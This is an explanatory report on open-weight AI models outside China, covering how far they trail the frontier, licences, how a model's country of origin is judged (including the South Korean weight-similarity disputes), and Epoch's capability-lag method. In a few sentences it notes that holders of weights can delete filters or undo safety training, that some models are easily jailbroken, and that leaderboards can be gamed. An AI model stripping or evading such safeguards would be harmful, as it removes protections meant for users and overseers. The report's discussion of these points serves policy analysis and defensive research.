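# Open-weight AI outside China: the labs, how far they trail the frontier, and what bans would change

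## What open-weight models are and why their country of origin matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Llama, from the American company Meta, is open-weight, as are the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since 2025 most of the strongest open-weight models have come from China, though labs in the United States, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and other countries also release open-weight models.

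A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) describes a language model as an enormous collection of these numbers. As the model takes in text, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict, and then write, plausible text. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, and they fit in a file, but the file alone is not quite enough to work with. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and code that runs the model on any input.

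Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product without paying to develop it.

### What a download makes possible

The most obvious use of an open-weight model is running it privately. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone. Its copy of the model also stays the same. By contrast, Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work. A downloaded model also gives its user the full set of probabilities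 behind each word, while a chat service returns only text. These probabilities are usually used to estimate how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis.

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This can adapt the model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the weights and decide what to allow. Users of open weights make that decision themselves and can turn the result into a commercial product. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to help build its Composer 2 coding agent. Thinking Machines, another American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

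The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. Developers train both open and closed models to refuse certain requests, and a closed provider can also add filters and monitoring on its own servers. Anyone who holds the weights can delete the filtering code, train the model on harmful examples, or undo the earlier safety training. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that removing harmful material from the training data beforehand works ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach its high capability thresholds even after adversarial retraining. That result depends on how capable the models were to begin with, and Bengio and colleagues still consider it uncertain how well these defences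 work in the real world.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take down a model's page, which stops many casual users, but it cannot remove copies on private disks or other hosts. Flaws are also harder to correct. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. A government that acts after publication therefore has to deal with copies already stored in many places.

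Users need powerful hardware to run a large open-weight model themselves. Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Outlook Business reported in August 2026 that analysts expected few users to run it on their own infrastructure. For most people, open weights mean they can choose which company hosts the model. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

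### Weights, data and licences

Journalists and politicians often call all open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. A fully open model includes all three, with no restrictions on use. The missing material matters to anyone who wants to know what went into a model or why it behaves as it does. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights are enough for testing and comparing models, but that explaining their inner mechanisms sometimes also requires the training data or code.

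Open models differ both in what the developer publishes and in what the licence permits. Bengio and colleagues rank them on a single scale from closed to fully open, but their examples fit better on two. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM's weights, data and code under a licence that restricts some uses. DeepSeek released R1 without its training data, but under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Meta's Llama models are more restricted in both respects, with restrictive licence terms and no training code.

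*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, compares successive releases from the same companies and shows that Chinese licences loosened between 2024 and 2025. Moonshot partly reversed this with K3.

| Model | Released | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3-billion-parameter version (Alibaba) | September 2024 | Alibaba's own | Research use only |
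| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Almost none |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Few; includes a patent grant |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Moonshot's own | Firms that sell access to models and take in over $20 million in twelve months need a separate agreement before any commercial use |

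A licence binds firms with lawyers and assets but does little to stop anyone else, because the file works the same for a person who ignores the terms. The K3 clause still changes the position of large cloud companies. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Such a platform could offer earlier Kimi models without dealing with Moonshot, but to offer K3 it has to sign a contract with the company. American law can regulate a contract with a Chinese company more easily than a download.

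### From Llama to the Chinese labs

Meta made open-weight language models popular when it released Llama in 2023. Many Chinese labs at first built on Llama and its architecture. Moonshot, founded that year, kept its first Kimi model closed. According to Webster and Xu, the response was so poor that the company switched to open weights for later generations.

The change became visible in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. The chipmaker Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. In June, Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. The White House named open-weight models a strategic asset in its AI Action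 Plan in July, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.

By September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Chinese developers as a whole were only slightly ahead of American ones, with 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 compared with 15.8%. The gap was much wider among new fine-tuned and derivative models. Of those that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025, 63% were based on Chinese models. These figures don't show what companies run on private servers, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source tracks this.

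Their brief also counts open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. On 4 December 2025, five Chinese labs had 22 releases ranked above the best American open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Of the 25 highest-ranked open-weight entries, 23 were Chinese, one was American and one was French (Mistral Large 3).

The count gives a fair picture of the time, with some qualifications. Alibaba and DeepSeek made 15 of the 22 releases counted, and some of these were two modes of one model. The gaps in score were also modest. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 led with 1442 points, against 1429 for Mistral Large 3 and 1368 for gpt-oss-120b. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer GLM-4.6 to the French model in about 52% of decided comparisons and to the American one in about 60%. Meinhardt and colleagues also note that developers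 can game this kind of leaderboard.

A more serious complication is that the same table ranks the models differently by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten evaluations. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 59, ahead of GLM-4.6 at 56 and behind only three of the other listed models. Mistral Large 3 has the lowest score listed, 40. Whether France or the United States had the best open-weight model outside China in December 2025 therefore depended on the measure used.

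### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on its own platform. Demand exceeded its computing capacity, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days. It released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active at a time because its layers hold 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and it uses 16 of them for each piece of text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper that examined the published configuration, lists Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release up to then.

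K3 drew attention because it competed on quality. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and below Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Company benchmarks deserve some suspicion, but the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also found K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens (the units developers use to measure text). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87, while Fable 5 cost $50.

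American officials responded within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*) and accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a sharp critic of a world dominated by open weights, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. By 28 July, people in Silicon Valley were arguing about whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models altogether (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*).

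### What depends on the country

With a closed service, the developer's country determines, for example, which government can demand the data and which can order the company to cut off a customer. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines, or with a trusted host, removes most of that exposure, but the developer's home country still influences the model itself. Chinese content rules shape how labs there select data and train their models, although investigators have found the resulting political censorship fairly easy to remove. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found DeepSeek's models on average twelve times more susceptible to jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) than comparable American ones. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report both findings, knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

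Dependence on the next release is harder to escape. A company that downloaded K3 in July 2026 can use it indefinitely, but rivals will move on to better models, and the company can follow them for free only if someone keeps publishing weights. Beijing has supported open models, and at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that this support will last, and think a serious accident or a perceived threat to national security could quickly reverse it. A government can forbid developers under its authority to publish weights (a release ban), or forbid people and firms on its territory to use, host or buy certain models (a use ban). A model's origin determines which governments can ban its release, and is likely to be the reason other governments ban its use.

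Such a rule would affect a good deal of daily work. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the five most used models on OpenRouter, by weekly volume of text, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers may care more about price than most AI users do, but those who rely on these models would need replacements. The arrival of K3 therefore raised the questions of who else can supply open models and how good those models are.

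Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* listed candidates including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models and several Japanese companies. One of the Japanese entries, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, uses the work of American labs as interchangeable infrastructure, so it is an odd choice for an independent supplier.

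To estimate what a proposed ban would change, one can remove the models it would cover from a list and see how many months the best remaining model trails the frontier, the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. This requires a measure of each model's lag and a rule for assigning each model to a country, since a product can carry one country's brand but use another country's weights. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but they pooled all countries and gave no separate figure for France or South Korea.

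## How to tell which country a model comes from

A model's country could mean where its developer is headquartered, where the training computers were, which country paid for it, or which country its base model (the pretrained model the developer started from) came from. Often these are all the same country. When they differ, the choice of definition can determine whether a country appears to have a strong open-weight model of its own.

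### Headquarters, training site and funding

The location of a lab's headquarters is usually public, which makes it the easiest criterion to apply, but it can be ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models across many benchmarks, labels each model with the country of the organisation behind it. One of its tables, with models up to December 2025, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United Kingdom and the United States, and older DeepMind models, such as Chinchilla and Gopher, under the United Kingdom only. A later table lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United States alone. DeepMind began as a London company and Google now owns it, so either label is defensible.

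The choice matters most for Britain. In the earlier table, the best open-weight model with a British label is Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B, which scores 130.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure that gives each model a single score. If Google DeepMind counts as American, the best British model is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, released in July 2023, which scores 116.6. Even that model is based on an American one, Meta's Llama 2, according to the July 2026 version of the model list that Kalra (2025) introduced for the European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open AI models are.

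The training site helps show which government could have inspected the work or cut off the chips. Developers often don't disclose it, and they can rent computers abroad. BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration's model, would count as French by training site because the team trained it on a public supercomputer in France, although Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the work, has its headquarters in New York.

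Funding is a difficult test to apply. A sovereign model is one that a government funds or promotes so that the country depends less on foreign AI, but governments don't always do both. SK Telecom entered its A.X K1 model in a South Korean government contest, but Computer Weekly reports that the company developed it on chips it had obtained itself, "without government support". According to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for three other teams to use in the first round. It also shared purchased data with every team and gave each about $2 million to buy more. The claim that A.X K1 had no government support therefore seems to apply only to its chips. A rule based on funding would have to specify how much public money makes a model national, and which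 kinds of help count.

### Models built on foreign bases

In each of these cases, a developer in one country started from weights trained in another:

| Model | Developer's country | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, first version (MBZUAI and G42) | United Arab Emirates | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) |
| Llama-Sherkala (G42) | United Arab Emirates | Llama 3.1 (Meta, United States) |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | United States | Kimi (Moonshot AI, China) |
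| Cogito (Deep Cogito) | United States | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) |
| Stable Beluga 2 (Stability AI) | United Kingdom | Llama 2 (Meta, United States) |
| SOLAR-10.7B (Upstage) | South Korea | Mistral 7B (Mistral AI, France) |

K2 Think is the most politically awkward of these because the UAE government, which wanted independence from foreign suppliers, promoted a model whose starting weights came from Alibaba. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released it in September 2025 with the Emirati technology company G42. It has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, calls it a flagship sovereign model and notes that it appeared months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data centre project.

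Chavez draws on an index of sovereign AI projects that he compiled with two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The index covers governments outside the United States and China, and in January 2026 it contained 50 projects to develop language models. Of the 40 that disclosed how they were working, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a base named 36 bases between them, since some used several:

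| Base model family | Developer | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

The three American families make up 23 of the 36, or 64%. This share also depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind. If its Gemma models counted as British, the share would fall to 47%.

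The totals don't show a recent shift toward Qwen. Before 2025 only one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used it. Four more followed in 2025, one in each quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2 Think. The last new project built on Mistral was Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025, even though European politicians spent much of that year talking about AI sovereignty. Chavez estimates that Chinese models could account for roughly 25% of new sovereign builds by the end of 2027 if Qwen keeps gaining one project every three months. That is a long extrapolation from four projects, and Alibaba has signalled that it may publish fewer models. The index also counts a small academic project the same as a national flagship, so it measures how often governments choose a base model, not how many people use the result.

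Most of these projects in turn add to the supply of open models. Chavez counts 37 that have released weights, 26 of them under permissive licences, and 6 more that have promised to release theirs.

### How outsiders check a claim of training from scratch

Ten of the 50 projects don't disclose their approach, and a company that does may have reasons to exaggerate its independence. The July 2026 list from the European Open Source AI Index gives the base of several well-known models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Kimi K2.5 and LG's EXAONE, as "unspecified". This means only that the index doesn't name a base, not that the models have a hidden one. Outsiders can find out more by examining the released files and any training records.

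The quickest check is the configuration file, which lists features of the architecture such as the number of layers and their width. Further training normally leaves these settings unchanged, so two models with identical files may share an origin. They may also share only a design, because anyone can copy a published architecture and train it from random parameters. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds current models surprisingly similar in structure even to GPT-2 from 2019. Models with different settings can still share an origin. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists Mistral 7B as the base of Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B, which has about 50% more parameters, so Upstage must have enlarged the network.

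The tokenizer is another clue. A model learns a set of parameters for each unit in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a developer who reuses another model's weights usually keeps its tokenizer. If two long vocabularies match entry for entry, one team almost certainly took the other's. But a team can borrow a tokenizer and train its weights from scratch, or reuse the weights and later replace the tokenizer.

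Comparing the parameters themselves reveals more. Analysts often use cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. They multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average from its entries.

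Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation give nearly the same answer for most of a model's parameters, which scatter around zero. They can differ greatly for the parameters of layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescale the signals inside the network. Developers usually set all of these to 1 before training, and most stay positive throughout, so the lists of LayerNorm parameters from two unrelated models point in roughly the same direction. If the entries in each list vary by about 18% around their average, the expected cosine similarity of two unrelated lists is 1/(1 + 0.18²), or about 97%, while their expected Pearson correlation is zero.

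High similarity across the large weight matrices, by both measures, is very strong evidence of a common origin. Low similarity is less conclusive, because long further training moves the parameters away from their starting point, and a developer who wanted to hide the base model could reorder the units within a layer without changing how the model behaves.

Training records can be evidence that a model was trained from scratch. A training log records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss starts very high and falls steeply when the parameters are random at first, but starts much lower when training begins from another model's weights. A company could invent a log or take one from a different run. Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training, are harder to fake because outsiders can run them and check whether their performance matches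 the log. A complete series of checkpoints, from near-random parameters to the released model, is about as close to proof as outsiders can get.

None of these checks can rule out distillation, because training on another model's text doesn't copy its parameters. Inkling's early training used data from Kimi K2.5, which is a form of dependence but doesn't make Kimi its base model.

### The dispute over Chinese parts in South Korean models

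In January 2026 the South Korean government had to apply such checks to the five teams in its contest. The Ministry of Science and ICT had asked for domestic models designed and pretrained from scratch and had excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. It also required models to be free of licensing problems with other companies.

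On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, in The Asia Business Daily, quotes a post in which he objected that taxpayers were paying for a suspected copy. His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between LayerNorm parameters in the two models.

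Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and streamed it on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued LayerNorm parameters look alike in most language models, and compared Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both use the same alphabet. According to KoreaTechDesk, he showed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves that began high and fell gradually, while scores on the MMLU knowledge test rose. The company also presented Pearson correlations, which it said showed no overlap with the Chinese model.

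Using Pearson correlation addressed the main weakness in Ko's evidence, which was that two unrelated LayerNorm lists could also have a cosine similarity of about 96.8%. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism. A less helpful figure from the session, reported by KoreaTechDesk, is that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched the Chinese model's. That is about 400,000 of 100 billion, or roughly the number of LayerNorm parameters a model this size would have. The figure may therefore reflect how little of the model Ko had compared, rather than how much of the rest differs.

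Upstage was also accused of taking a particular model's source code and tampering with the licence, which Kim denied. He told Digital Today that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, under the Apache 2.0 licence, to make its model easier to run, and had since corrected the wording that credits the source. Code for running a model contains no trained parameters, so borrowing it does not affect whether the weights are new.

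Ko apologised on 3 January for raising the matter so suddenly. He said he had wanted to alert the public quickly, before further cross-checking, according to the statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The ministry still put Solar Open through another round of verification. Upstage had the stronger case, because it offered direct evidence that training started from random weights, and Ko's test could not distinguish a copy from an independent model.

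The case against Naver was much stronger than the one against Upstage. Within days, developers compared the vision encoder in Naver's HyperCLOVA X model with one from Alibaba's Qwen family. A vision encoder turns images into numbers the language model can process. NewsSpace (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the averages. Subtracting them made almost no difference, so the explanation that cleared Upstage did not apply to Naver.

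Naver admitted using the Chinese encoder. It said it had chosen a proven, standard component for engineering reasons, and compared the encoder to an optic nerve that passes signals to the model. A company representative said a team should develop the generative model itself but need not retrain encoders. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver added that it could switch to its own encoder later.

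This defence has some merit. The encoder is a separate network that feeds the language model, and a user who types only text doesn't need it. The Asia Business Daily warned that Naver's model might become unusable if Alibaba withdrew permission, but the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba has used for Qwen3, is irrevocable by its terms. If a supplier withdrew permission for an encoder under that licence, the company that borrowed it would lose future versions but keep the copy it already has.

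The rules were also unclear. Kan and colleagues report that the government clarified them only after the teams had submitted their models. It then allowed foreign architectures but required teams to train every component, even auxiliary ones, from freshly initialised weights. Naver, which Kan and colleagues found had also used a Qwen audio encoder, plainly failed that standard. Yoo (2026) reported in *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round* on 16 January that the government had excluded Naver for not meeting the independence requirements, while teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

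SK Telecom's claim rested on more ordinary evidence. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters that the company trained from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. The team chose the size of the model's vocabulary using scaling laws, which predict how performance changes with size and computing power. That choice would suit a tokenizer made for this model, but a company's own report cannot independently establish where its weights came from. The government's decision to let the team advance adds some support for the claim.

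Some outsiders thought the government had drawn the line in the wrong place. AJP's *South Korea's 'sovereign AI' push stumbles as Naver, Kakao step aside* cites Kim Yoo-seok of the Chey Institute for Advanced Studies, who argued for balancing self-reliance with international ties. Naver did not enter the extra round to find a replacement team, but it did replace the disputed part. In June 2026, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* presented the company's own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, and a small model built on it.

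### The rule from here on

A model's country is where its developer was headquartered when the model was released. A subsidiary is assigned its parent company's country, so Google DeepMind's Gemma models are American. This report always lists the origin of the base model too, along with that of any important component containing another developer's trained weights. For example, K2 Think is an Emirati model on a Chinese base, and the HyperCLOVA X model from the contest is a South Korean model with a Chinese vision encoder.

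Classifying a model by its developer's headquarters is useful for analyzing release bans, because headquarters largely determine which government could impose one. The base model matters for a ban on use, because a state that prohibits Chinese models may or may not include foreign models derived from them. A developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch is unverified unless someone outside the company has checked it.

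## How to turn benchmark scores into months behind

Two measures describe how far a model trails the frontier. The score gap is the difference in points between the frontier and the model on the same date. The lag is the number of months since the frontier first exceeded the model's score. Suppose the frontier rises above 140 points on 1 January and reaches 148 by 1 July, when a developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 140. The model has a score gap of eight points and a lag of six months.

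Let F(t) be the frontier score on date t, and let s be the score of the model in question. The score gap on date t is F(t) − s. The lag is t − T, where T is the date the frontier score first rose above s. T stays fixed after that date, so the lag grows by one day every day. The score gap changes only when someone releases a new best model.

Lags in months can be compared across benchmarks, while a gap of eight points may be trivial on one and enormous on another. But a lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving as well as on the model, so the same eight points make a longer lag in a slow year than in a fast one.

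### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark measures the frontier for long. Nearly every model fails a hard new test, and a few years later the best models get almost everything right. The ECI avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks, old and new, on one scale. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams.

The method gives every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

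1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one far above it should score close to 100%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, but its estimated capability is less certain if it has only a few results.

AI capability has no natural unit, so Epoch sets its scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. All other scores can change as new results come in.

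### How Epoch arrived at four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far the world's best open-weight models had trailed the frontier since the start of the year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those released by then. They found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that one. They counted the days between the two dates as that day's lag, then averaged the lags over the period.

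Whether one model is significantly better than another depends on how uncertain their scores are. To estimate that uncertainty, the researchers drew bootstrap samples, which are sets of results picked at random from all their benchmark results. They put each result back after drawing it, so some appeared several times in a set and others not at all. They then recalculated every model's score from each set.

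Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.45, with an interval from 150.79 to 161.36. These intervals overlap a great deal, but one sample can push many scores up or down together, so the researchers compared the two models within each sample. If the same samples raise both models, their order may be more certain than the overlap suggests.

An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the researchers required the open-weight model's point estimate (the single best guess at its score) to be strictly higher. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

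A four-month lag is hard to reconcile with an eight-point gap. Epoch compares the eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier rose by about 1.1 points a month, and at that pace eight points would take more than seven months. Much of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older rival even if it loses to that rival in 94% of samples. Four months is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess, and six months is the better figure to remember.

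The daily calculation is easier to follow with point estimates. Three models led the open-weight field in turn during the period:

| Best open-weight model | Dates in 2026 | ECI | First frontier model above it | Lag, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1–26 January | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January–19 April | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 to 8.4 months |
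| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April–28 May | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored higher than Kimi K2.5 from 7 April but fell just short of GPT-5, so including it would not change the lags. Each change of leader shortened the lag, which then grew until the next one. The lag averages about seven months over all 148 days, a month more than Epoch found with its strict rule. The published table is not detailed enough to explain the difference. The same exercise gives an average score gap of just over eight points, which agrees with Epoch's.

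All three leaders are Chinese. Epoch's four-month lag is for the best open-weight model in the world, so it is a poor guide to how far behind the remaining models would be if a country banned Chinese ones. On the same measure and date, a single country's lag is at least as long as the worldwide lag. In 2023 and 2024, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and several Chinese labs all held the top place at different times. The last American model to hold it in the May table was Microsoft's Phi-4, which led for two weeks in December 2024 before DeepSeek released V3.

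Two other Epoch AI estimates are easy to confuse with this one. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points. That average covered January 2023 to October 2025, so the rise to four months doesn't by itself show that the lag is growing. Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This estimate includes closed Chinese models and leaves out the American and French open-weight models that sometimes led in the first two years.

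### Two worked examples

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.60 in the May edition of the table. GPT-5 Pro had raised the frontier to 150.21 in October 2025. The first model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45. Kimi K2.6's lag at release is the time from 18 November to 20 April, which is 153 days, or 5.0 months.

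The best model available on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, with a score of 157.73, so Kimi K2.6 started 6.1 points behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35. This widened the score gap to almost 7.8 points but increased the lag in time by only three days.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and it scores 140.79. The first model to beat that score was the full o1, which scores 142.83 and was released to developers on 17 December 2024. The best model before it, o1-mini, scores 136.68. So gpt-oss-120b was 231 days, or 7.6 months, behind the frontier at release. It scored 7.3 points below o3-pro, the frontier model at the time, and the gap grew to 9.2 points when GPT-5 came out two days later.

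The lag of gpt-oss-120b has kept growing since then. If gpt-oss-120b was still the best American open-weight model on 28 May 2026, American open-weight models were 17.3 months behind the frontier on that date. Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind. The American lag would fall if an American lab published an open-weight model that scored at least as high as o1. A smaller improvement would not reduce it, because the frontier passed every score between 136.7 and 142.8 on the same day.

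Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, improved on Kimi K2.6 without changing China's lag. In a later edition of the table, Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.72, compared with 151.41 for Kimi K2.6. Both are still below Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is still counted from 18 November 2025. GLM-5.2 had a lag of 6.9 months on the day it came out, the same as Kimi K2.6 would have had on that date.

These steps also mean that a tiny change in a score can move the lag by months. In the May edition, GLM-5.1 scores 149.94, just below GPT-5, and its lag at release is 8.0 months. In the later edition, Epoch raised its estimate for the unchanged model by 0.7 points to 150.67, just above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first frontier model above it is then Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag at release falls to 4.6 months.

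### What other measures give

Several groups have measured the worldwide lag without the ECI. In 2026, independent analysts compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, meaning their questions are not openly available. On most benchmarks, they set a threshold every five percentage points. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, which gave a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts collected about 110 such measurements across the 17 benchmarks.

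Two government bodies have looked for the closed models that an open model most resembles. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. It found the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The time between the release of each matched closed model and the release of GLM-5.2 gives the lag in months.

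Epoch AI has also applied its approach to narrower skills. Its *Open-weight models* page includes a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in October 2026. The page also reports a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in 60 photographs.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
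| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Stopwatch analysis, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
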